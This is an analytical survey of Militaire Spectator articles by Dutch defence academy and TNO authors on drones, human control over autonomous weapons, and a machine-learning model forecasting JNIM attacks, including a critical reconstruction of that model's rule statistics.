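# Netherlands Defence Academy authors on military AI in Militaire Spectator

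## The journal, the academy and the authors

*Militaire Spectator* is the Dutch journal of military science. It first appeared in 1832 and is the oldest periodical in the Netherlands still in print, as Major General Robert Adang noted in its *Jubileumeditie september 2025* (2025) (Anniversary Edition September 2025). Officers, officials and academics write in it, mostly in Dutch, about strategy, operations, military history, personnel and technology. Since about 2014 some of them have argued in it about new military technology, including drones, autonomous weapons and data analysis for military decisions. Many of these authors work or study at the Netherlands Defence Academy (NLDA), which trains the country's officers. Others belong to civilian universities or to TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, which does much of the defence ministry's technical research.

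Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people need intelligence, such as recognising objects or making plans. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a computer derives patterns or rules from data instead of receiving them from a programmer. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) voor Defensie* (Artificial Intelligence for Defence), by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), lists machine learning's main uses as finding connections in large databases, labelling new data and forecasting trends from past ones. A drone is an uncrewed air, land or sea vehicle that a person steers remotely or that partly steers itself. Autonomy is the degree to which a system carries out a task without further human action. An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it.

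### Who owns, edits and reads the journal

The Dutch state owns the journal, with the minister of defence acting on its behalf. In 1972 the right to publish it passed to the Royal Association for Military Science (KVBK). Officers founded the association in 1865 because they felt the lack of a public debate on the poor state of the army. They organised debating evenings, and within a year the association had more than 600 members.

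In *Elf jaargangen Militaire Spectator (1992-2002)* (Eleven Volumes of Militaire Spectator), Terpstra (2003), a retired colonel and former editor of the journal, described its workings in detail and counted and classified everything the editors had printed over those years. The ministry wanted the journal to inform defence staff and interested outsiders, stimulate research, uphold professional standards and maintain a dialogue with society. Its intended readers were serving officers of the army, the air force and the military police and, from 1999, the ministry's more senior civil servants. The journal publishes eleven issues a year, which anyone can now read free online, according to a leaflet by the KVBK (2021).

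The colophon of the June 2026 issue of Militaire Spectator (2026) lists fifteen editors, ten of whom have a military rank, including the editor-in-chief, retired Lieutenant General R.G. Tieskens. The editorial office shares a postal address with the Netherlands Institute of Military History and uses a ministry e-mail address. The ministry therefore owns the journal, commissions it, and employs many of the people who edit, write and read it.

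The journal can still question official policy. In the June 2026 editorial, the board suggested that politicians might simplify or even abolish the procedure they had imposed on large defence purchases. But according to Terpstra, some officers whom the editors approached for an article held back critical remarks because of their post, or because they could not or would not question policy. Agreement among the journal's articles may therefore partly reflect what serving officers feel free to write.

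### What the different kinds of text are worth

Each article carries its author's name, and the author is responsible for its content. Terpstra stressed that approving an article does not mean the editors agree with it. They judge drafts on relevance to readers, timeliness, structure, consistency and language, and assess the method only if the author presents the article as scientific. One editor may highly praise a draft that another considers the worst they have ever read.

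Academic authors increasingly wanted a stricter review procedure, so the editors created a new section, which they introduced in Militaire Spectator's *The Netherlands Journal of War Studies* (2024). Its articles go through double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. The first five filled a special issue. The journal still publishes ordinary articles outside the section. A board of well-informed colleagues has approved any ordinary article about machine learning, but a specialist in the method may never have checked it.

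Editorials express the board's view. The editors take turns writing them, discuss and adopt them together, and publish them unsigned. A guest column gives a personal opinion in at most a thousand words, and the editors ask that its facts be correct and verifiable. Senior officials also write guest columns. The January 2026 issue of Militaire Spectator (2026), whose cover subject is drone sightings, includes one by the ministry's secretary-general, its highest civil servant.

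Readers can answer an article under the heading *Meningen van anderen* (Opinions of Others), and the original author normally replies in the same issue. This is the journal's main public check on what it prints, but it is a limited one. Terpstra counted 73 such responses to 738 articles in eleven years, about one for every ten. The lack of a response is therefore weak evidence that colleagues accepted an argument.

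Reports of meetings need the most caution. On 30 November 2017 Frans Osinga, then a professor at the academy, discussed autonomous weapons in The Hague with a TNO researcher and a campaigner from the peace organisation PAX. The journal's copy editor, Van Nijnatten (2017), reported on the evening in *Autonome wapens* (Autonomous Weapons), giving each speaker a few paragraphs of summary and quotation. Such a report shows what a speaker was prepared to defend before an audience on a given day, without the reasoning or sources that the same person would have to supply in an article.

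### The academy and why its people write for colleagues

The NLDA houses the Faculty of Military Sciences, where civilian and military staff teach future and serving officers and do research. The Ministerie van Defensie singled out the NLDA among the defence organisation's knowledge centres in the *Strategische Kennis Agenda* (Strategic Knowledge Agenda), the ministry's first programme of research needs. Students write bachelor's and master's theses there, and the KVBK awards a prize for the best ones in military science. The association also runs its membership administration from the faculty's address in Breda.

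The academy and the journal have long been connected. Professors contributed 72 pieces between 1992 and 2002, and most of these professors came from the Royal Military Academy, the officers' school in Breda that is now part of the NLDA. Terpstra also found that the share of authors with a university degree rose over the period, and thought this unsurprising because officers had gained more chances to study.

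The journal's readership is an obvious attraction for an officer with a research post. In Terpstra's figures, 458 of 607 military authors (counting a person again for each article) were majors, lieutenant colonels or colonels. Lieutenants and captains wrote much less. A major working on a doctorate can use the journal to reach equals and superiors in their own language, including people who may one day buy the equipment or write the doctrine under discussion. An international academic journal would offer more scholarly credit but reach far fewer Dutch officers.

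Many of the authors hold several positions at once. Paul Ducheine, a brigadier general in the military legal service, combined the academy's chair of cyber warfare with a special chair at the University of Amsterdam. Roy Lindelauf is professor of Data Science in Military Operations at the NLDA and holds a special chair in Data Science, Safety & Security at Tilburg University. Lindelauf also leads the Data Science Center of Excellence, which belongs to the academy and the ministry. These roles involve studying data analysis, teaching it to officers and dealing directly with the organisation that would use it. They give Lindelauf unusual knowledge of the subject and a professional interest in its success.

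### Who wrote what

Army majors Marnix Provoost and Jeroen Vleij are doctoral researchers at the academy. Provoost, a doctoral candidate at Leiden University, studies how the formation of states and revolts against them affect each other. He wrote *Machine learning in militaire besluitvorming* (Machine Learning in Military Decision-Making) with Lindelauf and the air force captain Laura Mostert. Vleij studies uncrewed systems and the future of warfare. He wrote an October 2024 article on drones with two people from outside the academy (Vleij, Levels and Schouwenaars, 2024). Mark Levels is a Maastricht sociologist who supervises Vleij's doctorate, and Jean-Pierre Schouwenaars leads a project for a security campus at the Oirschot army base. The three state in their author note that they all served in infantry combat posts and that none has any interest in the drone industry.

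Osinga's affiliation changed over time, so the date of each publication matters. In 2017 Osinga spoke as an air commodore and NLDA professor. By September 2025, when the four-part series *Een nieuwe Militaire Revolutie?* (A New Military Revolution?) appeared, Osinga had retired from the air force and held a chair at Leiden. Osinga's co-author on the series, Adelbert Bronkhorst, is director of science at TNO. The series belongs to the same debate, but neither author was at the academy when it came out.

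People at TNO had been writing on these questions for years. Geveke (2016), then TNO's defence director, surveyed new technology in *Technologische revoluties en Defensie* (Technological Revolutions and Defence). Meessen, Bronkhorst and Geveke (2018) wrote about forecasting the distant future of the armed forces in *Imagineering Future Defence*.

The table is a selection. It gives each author's post at the time of publication.

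| Date | Author and post | Relation to the academy | Subject and main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| July/August 2016 | Geveke, defence director at TNO | Outside author | New technology: cheap civilian inventions give the armed forces new options and create new threats |
| December 2017 | Van Nijnatten, copy editor, reporting remarks by Osinga, air commodore and NLDA professor | Osinga: staff | Autonomous weapons: a ban is no option, because the technology comes from the civilian sector |
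| December 2018 | Meessen and colleagues, with Geveke and Bronkhorst of TNO | Outside authors | Forecasting: studies of the future must treat technology, politics and economics together |
| October 2024 | Vleij and colleagues: an army major, a Maastricht professor and a campus project leader | Vleij: doctoral researcher; the others: outside co-authors | Drones: military drones are now everywhere |
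| September 2025 | Bronkhorst and Osinga, of TNO and Leiden University | Outside authors; Osinga: former staff | Military revolution: new technology is not enough without new tactics, doctrine, organisation or strategy |
| June 2026 | Mostert, Provoost and Lindelauf: an air force captain, an army major and an NLDA professor | Provoost: doctoral researcher; Lindelauf: staff; Mostert: serving officer | Machine learning: predictive models help more by explaining an armed group than by forecasting exactly |

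Osinga, Bronkhorst and Geveke each appear twice in it. Colonel Peter Pijpers is another regular. A footnote by Schenk (2018) in *IT-innovatie bij Defensie* (IT Innovation in Defence) cites Pijpers's June 2014 article *De twitterende tegenstander* (The Tweeting Opponent). In 2024 Pijpers helped to set up the peer-reviewed section, and in June 2026 he co-wrote an article on what the armed forces can learn from police cyber operations.

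The authors also form a small circle. Roorda (2015) thanked Ducheine and Merel Ekelhof for comments on *NATO's Targeting Process*, a legal study published elsewhere. Ekelhof's May 2015 article on autonomous weapons and meaningful human control gave Dutch readers a definition they could use. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough judgement and influence over the use of force to be responsible for it. When these authors agree, they may have read one another's drafts.

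Other contributors to Militaire Spectator also wrote about drones. In the November 2025 issue, Robbert van Rossum (2025) wrote that drones are used at every level of the war in Ukraine but are not the superweapons that media reports sometimes suggest. Polderman (2026) discussed the drone sightings that had disrupted airports in Belgium and Germany.

### How to tell whether an article had influence

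Whether an article is right does not determine how much influence it has. Evidence of influence on the Dutch armed forces can take three forms: an official text cites the article, the author receives a task or post in the same field, or policy later changes in the way the author wanted.

A citation is the most direct of these, because it shows that the people who drafted the policy knew the article. It has to come from an official text, and it does not show that the article changed their minds. HCSS, a security think tank in The Hague, reproduces an article from the newspaper *Reformatorisch Dagblad* that quotes Ekelhof's definition from the journal. Her wording had evidently reached the general public, but this does not show whether the ministry used it.

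An article can have led to an appointment only if it was published first. Lindelauf already led the Data Science Center of Excellence when the June 2026 article appeared, so it cannot have led to that appointment. Even when the article came first, the ministry may have appointed someone for the expertise they drew on to write it.

Later policy is the easiest evidence of the articles' influence to find, but also the weakest. Five months after Ekelhof's article, two government advisory bodies, the AIV and the CAVV, published *Autonome wapensystemen* (2015) (Autonomous Weapon Systems), whose subtitle refers to the need for meaningful human control. But diplomats and campaigners had been discussing that idea at the United Nations since 2014, and the advisers could have found it there. The same problem arises with drones. In the month Vleij and colleagues published their article, defence minister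 Ruben Brekelmans announced in Kyiv that advanced drones would have priority in Dutch military aid, and pledged €400 million, as Vrijsen (2025) reported in *Nederland wil pionier zijn in de ontwikkeling van onbemande systemen* (The Netherlands Wants to Be a Pioneer in Developing Uncrewed Systems). A ministry needs more than a few weeks to prepare a pledge of that size, and the war in Ukraine is enough to explain both the article and the money.

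Policy has moved towards nearly everything these authors write about. The Ministerie van Defensie adopted a strategy for data science and AI for 2023 to 2027, and its five priority areas include uncrewed autonomous systems and decision support, according to the trade magazine Computable. In April 2025 State Secretary Gijs Tuinman wanted to invest €310 million that year in uncrewed systems and other innovations (Defensemirror.com, 2025, *Netherlands to Spend $352M on Drones, AI in 2025*). However, the journal printed about 67 articles a year in Terpstra's period, and with that many articles, at least one will usually have recommended what the ministry did next.

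Ministry policy can also influence articles. Authors who work for the ministry hear about its plans early, so an article that seems to anticipate a policy may reflect one that colleagues were already drafting. Timing is persuasive evidence that an article influenced policy only when there is also more specific evidence, such as an official who confirms having used the article, or a distinctive idea or phrase in the policy text that first appeared in the article.

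## Human control over autonomous weapons

### From armed drones to autonomous weapons

The journal's debate about autonomous weapons followed a narrower one about whether the Netherlands should arm remotely piloted drones. In 2012 the ministry wanted four long-endurance drones fully operational by 2016. Klapwijk and Meerveld (2012), two air force second lieutenants whose article began as an essay contest entry, wrote that the ministry did not yet need armed drones but required aircraft that could carry weapons later.

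The ministry chose the American MQ-9 Reaper, and in 2014 Roorda and Kruizinga debated in the journal whether to arm it. Roorda, who worked at the University of Amsterdam's centre for international law, supported arming it in a two-page piece, *Niks mis met bewapenen Nederlandse Reapers* (2014) (Nothing Wrong with Arming Dutch Reapers). The exchange distinguished automatic functions from autonomy. A drone that holds its altitude by itself carries out a fixed instruction, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses what to attack. Struijk and Ekelhof (2013) had made a similar distinction in an article on "killer robots", writing that automatic systems work in closed and structured settings and that people still steer drones.

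By this test an armed Reaper is not an autonomous weapon, no matter how much of the flying its computer does. Even PAX (2015), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, did not seek a ban on armed drones. Homan, a retired major general of marines, noted in Armex (2016) that a single Reaper needs 180 military personnel. Homan added that armed drones are not forbidden weapons, but that their use needs a legal basis and must satisfy the rules on sparing civilians and on proportionate force. Opponents of arming Dutch Reapers therefore had to base their case on how a government might use them.

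The Dutch government (2015) told parliament that it was not considering arming its Reaper drones, although their standard sensor unit could already point a laser at objects. In May 2023, the defence ministry announced that it would arm them. It would spend up to €250 million on laser-guided bombs and Hellfire missiles, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Dutch to Buy GBUs, Hellfire Missiles for MD-9 Reaper Drones* (2023). Jennings wrote in *Netherlands to arm Reaper UAVs* that the reasons were more flexibility and a shorter reaction time, and that six further Reapers due in 2026 would arrive ready to carry weapons.

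### Where Ekelhof looked for control

Merel Ekelhof published *Autonome wapens: Een verkenning van het concept Meaningful Human Control* (Autonomous Weapons: An Exploration of the Concept of Meaningful Human Control) in May 2015. She was a former intern at the academy, not a member of its staff, and thanked Ducheine in the article.

Ekelhof was reporting the usual definition of autonomous weapons, which the newspaper article at HCSS credits to her. It describes offensive systems that act without human control after activation. The word "offensive" excludes the guns and missiles that protect a ship or a base. "After activation" matters even more, because it limits the definition to what happens once somebody has switched the weapon on. By then, people may already have decided which target to attack, with which weapon, where and when.

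Ekelhof found the debate confused because its participants disagreed about what autonomy is. Researchers at TNO later cited her article on this point and concluded that this makes it hard to say what a ban should cover.

If people exercise control mainly before activation, an analysis of that control should examine targeting, the process by which a headquarters turns strategic goals into attacks on particular targets. Roorda took this approach in October 2015 and concluded that a weapon that performs targeting tasks without direct human input may be lawful in many situations, provided that the state follows steps like those in NATO's doctrine and that people make the critical decisions about when and how to use it. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, likewise treated targeting practice as central to any analysis of human control.

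In *Autonomous weapons*, Ekelhof (2018) compared meaningful human control with rival phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "sufficient human control". She thought the phrases had so much in common that disputes over them were mostly marginal. She also thought they all led people to focus too narrowly on the operator and the weapon and overlook the larger organisation in which both work.

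Philosophers valued the concept for a different reason. If a machine causes a wrongful death and nobody controlled it, there may be nobody to blame. *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 paper from Delft, calls this a "responsibility gap" and tries to close it with a theory of control borrowed from the debate on free will. By 2019, Ekelhof, who had explored the concept for Dutch officers four years earlier, no longer thought the debate should depend on it. Ekelhof wrote in the journal Global Policy that year that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice, and that it is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

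### The government's version

The ministers of foreign affairs and defence asked for advice on autonomous weapons in April 2015, a month before Ekelhof's article appeared, according to the AIV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). The Dutch government told parliament that the two ministries were also funding a doctoral project on meaningful human control, which had started early in 2015 under the supervision of VU University Amsterdam. Ekelhof was almost certainly the researcher, because the International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Merel Ekelhof*, says the same ministries commissioned her doctoral work at that university. Her article is therefore better evidence of the government's existing interest in the subject than of the journal's influence on the government.

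The advisers concluded that meaningful human control is always essential, and that people exercise it through decisions made before a weapon goes into action. According to the Dutch government's summary, control exists when people make conscious choices about using a weapon, based on adequate information about the target, the weapon and the context. The advisers saw no need for new rules, because this standard followed from existing law and the targeting process.

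Participants in the debate often describe control by a person's position relative to a "loop". Someone in the loop approves each attack, someone on the loop watches and can stop it, and someone out of the loop can do neither. The advisers added a "wider loop", which includes all the planning before activation. The left-wing green party GroenLinks objected and, according to the Dutch government, wanted control on the loop as a minimum and a ban on autonomous weapons. The cabinet considered even a moratorium unfeasible.

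### A test with seconds to spare

Goalkeeper, a gun that protects warships against incoming missiles, shows how far apart these positions are. The AIV noted that Goalkeeper and the Patriot air defence system can both select and attack targets themselves. An operator may be able to stop the gun, but Struijk and Ekelhof had already warned in 2013 that a person in this position may have only seconds to veto an attack.

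Goalkeeper with a supervising operator meets the minimum GroenLinks demanded. But to use the veto well, the operator must recognise within seconds that the computer is wrong, usually by relying on the same sensors that caused the error. Esther Chavannes, an analyst at HCSS, concluded that a person who may only press a button at the last stage no longer has control. She would require people to set limits beforehand and understand what the system will do within them.

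The advisers' standard works better in this case. A captain who switches the gun on while on the open sea, expecting missiles and knowing that no civil aircraft are near, has made an informed choice even if nobody can then react in time. Near a busy airport, the same captain lacks adequate information about what may cross the line of fire, and a veto hardly makes up for that.

But the standard becomes weaker as a weapon operates for longer and over a larger area. If a drone searches a region for hours, the context the commander approved may have changed before it finds a target. The cabinet's summary sets no limit on time or distance, so a single early decision could count as control over almost any later attack.

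### The meeting of November 2017

The three speakers in The Hague disagreed mainly about whom to trust with such limits. Osinga trusted the military organisation, saying in *Autonome wapens* that a drone operator does not pick a target alone and that commanders want to be in control, which slows the purchase of new technology. The Netherlands had only just acquired the Reaper drone. Osinga expected autonomous weapons to need another 20 to 30 years to mature and worried that they might destabilise relations between states or reach armed groups.

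Miriam Struyk, programme director of PAX and Ekelhof's co-author in 2013, wanted a treaty that would define meaningful human control and specify how to enforce it. She argued that people should always be able to recall a system, and asked who would answer for its actions and what would happen if someone hacked it. Twenty-two countries had called for a ban by then, but the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and Israel seemed to want neither a ban nor regulation.

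Osinga's argument that a ban is impossible because the technology is civilian does not answer Struyk. Civilian industry also makes the ingredients of chemical weapons, and states have banned the use of those ingredients as weapons without banning the chemistry behind them. Osinga's argument is stronger as a warning about enforcement, because inspectors cannot easily tell from a drone's exterior whether its software waits for human approval.

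Leon Kester of TNO treated human control as a matter of machine design. Kester said that people always determine right and wrong and can control even an AI more intelligent than themselves, as long as it never pursues goals of its own. But Kester admitted that a model of meaningful control is hard to design. Systems would have to understand what they are doing and work with people, and AI researchers knew little about how to achieve that.

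### TNO's rival answer

Kester and four TNO colleagues then set out such a design in the journal. Elands, Huizing and colleagues rejected the term "loop" because it suggests one person and one loop, when many people in different roles influence an attack. They also doubted that current practice meets the standard critics apply to machines. Software already helps estimate civilian damage, its designers have decided what counts as relevant information, and no single person oversees the whole chain. It is hard to say who was responsible when something goes wrong.

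One remedy would be to program the rules of engagement, the orders that say when soldiers may use force, into the machine. Such rules are easy to read, and breaches are easy to recognise. But no set of rules covers every situation, and rules can conflict. Elands and colleagues preferred a goal function, a formula that gives each possible outcome a value. Their example is a self-driving car that must balance travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety. In the simplest case the formula is a weighted sum, U = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …, where each g measures how well an outcome meets one goal and each w is the weight given to that goal.

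Different institutions would fill in the formula:

- The legislature sets the ethical and legal goals, including the laws of war, and publishes them.
- The government and the military authorities add the strategic goals and the rules of engagement for a mission.
- The commander combines these in a mission goal function.
- The system predicts the results of possible actions, selects the best plan and explains it, and the commander approves or vetoes it.
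- Courts judge afterwards who was responsible for any unlawful act.

The manufacturer tests the system beforehand, and the system may never change its own goals. It is meant to decide as qualified people would if they had enough time and information.

One advantage of the scheme over the wider loop is that politicians must state in advance how they weigh a military gain against a civilian death, and outsiders can inspect the answer. The scheme also makes small technical choices very important, since they may decide whether civilians live. Suppose that striking a rocket launcher now has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of killing civilians, worth −50, while waiting is certain to be worth 2. Striking has an average value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so a system that maximises average value would fire. A system that guards against the worst case would compare −50 with 2 and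 wait. Elands and colleagues mention both methods but do not say who should choose between them.

Their treatment of the veto is more troubling. A commander who overrides the machine's plan, which is derived from the goal function, must answer for disregarding limits set by the legislature or the military authorities, possibly before a court. A commander may abort the mission if the machine malfunctions or departs from its goals, but would have to recognise this under pressure. An officer who has doubts about a target and ten seconds to decide therefore has good reason to let the machine proceed. If the legislature has not supplied the ethical part of the function, the framework also lets a commander write it in a hurry, which brings back the burden the framework was meant to remove.

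Elands and colleagues acknowledged that research still had to validate their claims, and announced experiments on how people make moral trade-offs. They suggested adding some fixed rules as a "red line", though this would make decisions less optimal. Combining rules with the formula is more convincing than using the formula alone, because some prohibitions in the law of war, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, do not depend on how much an attacker would gain. Schraagen (2024) later argued in *Bounded Autonomy*, which is in TNO's repository, that machines only ever have autonomy within bounds.

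### Regulation, investment and the "moral high ground"

In a 2021 paper for the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, Belhaj of the liberal party D66 wanted the government to list the steps in targeting that a human must perform, and to refuse all investment in fully autonomous weapons. Such a list would be more specific than either the wider loop or a formula.

The AIV/CAVV update of 2021 distinguished fully from partially autonomous weapons and recommended a two-track policy. The tracks are regulation and investment, according to the subtitle of the English edition, the AIV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022). In its response, the Dutch government described one group of states that would ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and another that wanted a much wider ban. The Netherlands had long belonged to a group that had not committed itself. The government added that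 states still had not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon or on the difference between full and partial autonomy. It had complained about missing definitions as early as November 2013.

In December 2025 the editors of Militaire Spectator questioned the value of restraint in an unsigned editorial, "Moral high ground". They wrote that Western countries set human rights and ethical limits in law, while other powers consider the matter irrelevant. They asked whether keeping those limits while preparing for war might lead to defeat. Sensors now produce so much data that people can hardly process it or decide on it in time. Deterrence also requires a country to have weapons and be willing to use them, as with nuclear arms in the Cold War. The editors concluded that the moral high ground always belongs to the winner.

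The editors were right that speed puts pressure on human decisions, even when software only advises commanders. But their main example does not support their wider claim. They cited Israel's use of AI to choose targets quickly, and their footnote gives the example of Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets and drones. Iron Dome is a defensive system, like Goalkeeper, and the Dutch advisers' standard already allows for it. The editors did not name a Dutch rule that had delayed a weapon, and they gave no source for their statement that likely opponents are going further.

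Official diplomacy moved towards more regulation in 2025. The same editorial counts the Netherlands among the leading countries on the subject and mentions its contribution to that year's report by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which HCSS supported. Such work can influence international norms, but it does not specify which decisions a Dutch commander may leave to a machine.

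## Data analysis and machine learning in military decisions

### Software that advises commanders

Software can affect the use of force by advising the people who select targets. In 2015, Paul van Fenema and co-authors wrote about what the ministry could do with big data, meaning collections of data too large for people to analyse by hand. They advised it to proceed in small steps. By October 2024, a member of parliament for the right-wing party Forum voor Democratie had asked written questions about the ministry's Big Data Advanced Analytics Platform. Officials prepared to answer them in Rijksoverheid's *Beslisnota bij beantwoording SV Van Houwelingen (FVD)* (2024) (Decision Note on Answering Van Houwelingen's Written Questions).

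In *Digitaal orakel in camouflageprint* (Digital Oracle in Camouflage Print), a personal column in the journal, Müller (2023) writes that AI has achieved its first results among the staff officers who prepare military decisions, and that films about killer robots draw attention to the wrong part of the armed forces. Müller had worked as an operational diarist for the UN mission in Mali and knew how many briefings and intelligence reports come before a decision. The column's example is an April 2023 demonstration by the American company Palantir, whose software gathered information through a chat window, assessed the terrain and the enemy, and offered the commander several plans.

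Müller reassures readers that a human commander makes the final choice, but a commander who chooses among plans drawn up by software may never learn which plans it left out. Elands and colleagues had already warned in the journal that designers decide what counts as relevant information. Müller takes the Palantir example from an article called "War is messy. AI can't handle it", but does not discuss that objection in the column.

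### How the JNIM model works

Mostert, Provoost and Lindelauf (2026) give the journal's most detailed example of such advice in *Machine learning in militaire besluitvorming*. They modelled Jama'at Nasr al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), a jihadist coalition in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. Four armed groups formed it in March 2017 and pledged allegiance to al-Qaida, according to ODNI's *Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM)* (2026). The article opens with an attack on 8 January 2025 in which JNIM killed 28 Beninese soldiers near the borders with Niger and Burkina Faso.

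Mostert and colleagues set three design criteria. The model must be accurate, so that most of its forecasts match what happens. Commanders and intelligence analysts must be able to understand and explain the forecasts. The model must also help them prevent or limit the events it forecasts.

The data came from news media and other open sources, including ACLED, a project that records incidents in armed conflicts. They cover about 8,000 events between 2011 and 2022, which the team arranged in a table with 144 rows, one for each month. Some columns record what JNIM did, such as abducting people or attacking officials. Others record the circumstances, such as a travel ban, access to money or an arrest warrant for a member. Every variable is yes or no, so a month with one ambush looks the same as a month with thirty. In *Machine Learning Techniques to Predict Terrorist Attacks*, the book on which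 the article partly rests, Mostert, Lindelauf and Pulice (2025) used over 80 such circumstances to forecast almost 40 types of attack.

Algorithms then search the table for temporal probabilistic rules of the form "if condition C holds in month m, event A follows in month m + δ with a certain probability", where δ is at most six. In one of the article's examples, C is a travel ban combined with a month without government raids on JNIM's facilities, A is the release of hostages, and δ is six. An officer can read such a rule and disagree with it, which is harder to do with a percentage alone.

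### One rule worked through

Mostert and colleagues apply three rules to the attack in Benin. Under one of them, attacks of this kind tend to occur six months after a month in which a national government received foreign military aid and its security forces committed no sexual violence against the population. The article gives the rule's scores but not the monthly counts behind them, so the counts below are a reconstruction. Because of the six-month delay, only 138 of the 144 months have an outcome in the data, and one set of whole numbers fits all five scores.

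| | Attack six months later | No attack six months later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition held | 65 | 33 | 98 |
| Condition did not hold | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 71 | 67 | 138 |

The five scores follow from this table:

- Support is the share of all months in which the condition held and an attack followed: 65/138 = 0.47.
- Confidence is how often an attack followed when the condition held: 65/98 = 66%.
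- Negative confidence is how often an attack followed when the condition did not hold: 6/40 = 15%.
- Inverse confidence is the share of attack months that the condition preceded: 65/71 = 92%.
- Lift compares confidence with how often attacks happened anyway: (65/98) ÷ (71/138) = 1.29. A lift of 1 means that the condition makes no difference.

A good rule has high confidence and inverse confidence, low negative confidence, a lift above 1 and enough support. This rule separates the months fairly well. Attacks followed two thirds of the time when the condition held and less than a sixth of the time when it did not. Forecasts of attack or no attack based on the rule would have been right in 99 of the 138 months (72%), compared with 51% for forecasting an attack every month.

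The rule is likely to be less useful in practice. Its condition held in 98 months, so it would have forecast an attack in most months and been wrong in a third of those. The 72% also comes from the same months in which the algorithm found the rule, and forecasts for new months are usually worse.

The second rule uses foreign military aid and an undivided JNIM leadership to predict attacks five months ahead. The article gives it a lift of 1.7, which does not fit its other scores. Lift equals confidence times inverse confidence divided by support, here 0.65 × 0.94 ÷ 0.48, or about 1.27. A digit may have dropped out in printing. Attacks occurred in about half of all months, so even a perfect rule could not have reached a lift of 2, and the printed figure makes this rule look far stronger than it is. In the reconstruction, attacks followed 67 of the 103 months in which the condition held and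 4 of the other 36.

A third rule, one of the model's thirty main ones, has a much higher lift of 4.84. It links JNIM's public messages to a general audience with attacks on public transport six months later. Its support is only 0.07. Such attacks followed about 10 of the 19 months with these messages, compared with 5 of the other 119 months. The lift is high mainly because the attacks were rare. If two of the ten had not happened, confidence would drop from 53% to 42%, below the team's requirement that most forecasts come true.

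### Cause, trend and chance

Mostert and colleagues state that the rules show correlations, not causes. They still conclude that a model like theirs could help commanders steer more actively towards the outcomes they want, which their third criterion requires. To do that, commanders need to know what causes those outcomes. If attacks follow military aid, the aid may have provoked JNIM, or the government may have asked for help because it expected the attacks. A commander would respond very differently in the two cases.

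The data probably record no sexual violence by the security forces in most months, so this part of the condition excludes very little. A causal reading could be badly misleading, because it would suggest that such abuse protects the forces from attack.

*Mining for Causal Relationships* (2015), a study of Islamic State, said that earlier rule-learning of this kind found only correlations. It looked for rules that were both highly probable and likely to be causal. The later article on JNIM does not use such a method.

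A rising trend could also have produced the rules. JNIM did not exist for the first 74 of the 144 months, and the article does not explain whose attacks those rows contain. The groups that later merged were already active, but violence grew steeply. Boudiaf (2018), in *Sahel terrorism risk assessment*, counted 80.2% more jihadist attacks in 2017 than in 2015 across six countries in the region. If a circumstance was rare in the early years and common later, attacks will usually follow when it holds and seldom when it does not, even if the two are unrelated. Its scores will look good at a delay of four, five or six months.

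The reconstructed counts fit this explanation closely. Attacks occurred in 71 months, and JNIM existed for 70 months of the period. The match may be a coincidence, because the counts do not show which months had attacks. But if most of the attacks came after the merger, an analyst who knew only the merger date could have forecast them as well as the rule did. The team could check this by deriving the rules again using only the months since March 2017.

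The article's rules on attacks against civilians are suspect for the same reason. Such attacks followed an international travel ban five months later with a confidence of 97.9%, and an asset freeze four months later with a confidence of 95.9%. Adding a condition such as the absence of government raids raises the second figure to 97.9%. These are the highest figures in the article, but the article gives no lift or negative confidence for them. If JNIM attacked civilians in nearly every month of its later years, a rule for any sanction imposed in those years would have a confidence of almost 100%, whatever the sanction's effect. Because the table is so short, the gain from the extra condition can reflect only a few months.

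Some rules will fit well by chance, because an algorithm could test about three million of them against 144 months of data. Eighty circumstances, each present or absent, make about 12,600 possible pairs of conditions, and each pair can be combined with 40 types of attack and six possible delays. Minimum scores for support and confidence remove many of these chance fits, but the article mentions no correction for the number of rules tried.

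### Insight without a score

Researchers usually guard against chance findings by testing the rules on data that the algorithm has not seen. Such a test cannot show what causes the attacks, and a rule that only reflects a lasting trend may also pass. Mostert and colleagues compared their rules, based on data from 2011 to 2022, with incidents in 2023, but the article does not report the result. The publisher of their book says its models "accurately predict" almost 40 types of attack, but the description gives no score either. A useful result would compare the rules with a simple forecast, such as that JNIM will do next month what it did this month.

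The authors value predictive models more for showing the dynamics behind a group's behaviour than for their accuracy. They explain how this might work using a version of the intelligence cycle by the American author Edward Waltz, which runs from defining a problem, through collecting data and building a model, to a judgement with a stated degree of certainty. A rule can confirm or weaken an analyst's hypothesis about JNIM, or suggest one that nobody had considered, as with the public messages and the attacks on transport.

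This is a reasonable use for the rules, and a more modest one than steering an insurgency. An analyst who reads that transport attacks follow public messages can check whether those messages contained threats. The rules still need to be accurate, because a pattern that disappears in new data gives no insight into JNIM, and an analyst may lose weeks looking for its cause.

The authors also note that their data are purely quantitative, and that Waltz would add qualitative sources. They say that experts on the region should judge the rules, preferably in a blind comparison with real data, and that testing hypotheses properly would require a second model, built on variables that support a rival explanation. They acknowledge that their variables come from general theories about terrorist groups and need rewriting to suit JNIM.

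The article treats JNIM as an insurgency and calls the label "terrorist organisation" misleading. It describes a movement that provides schools and courts, makes alliances with local rulers and exploits grievances such as corruption. The article's model is designed to forecast violence, so it could miss a district where JNIM has stopped attacking because the group has taken over the government.

Benin is a hard test for other reasons. In a global study of terrorism forecasting led by Andre Python, algorithms did fairly well in places with many attacks but struggled in regions that had long been free of terrorism, according to a summary by Zhejiang University. Most of JNIM's violence took place in Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso, and according to the article, the group began frequently claiming attacks in northern Benin only in 2022, the last year of the data. The rules also don't predict where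 an attack will happen. They may help explain the January 2025 attack, but explaining an attack afterwards is much easier than warning of it.

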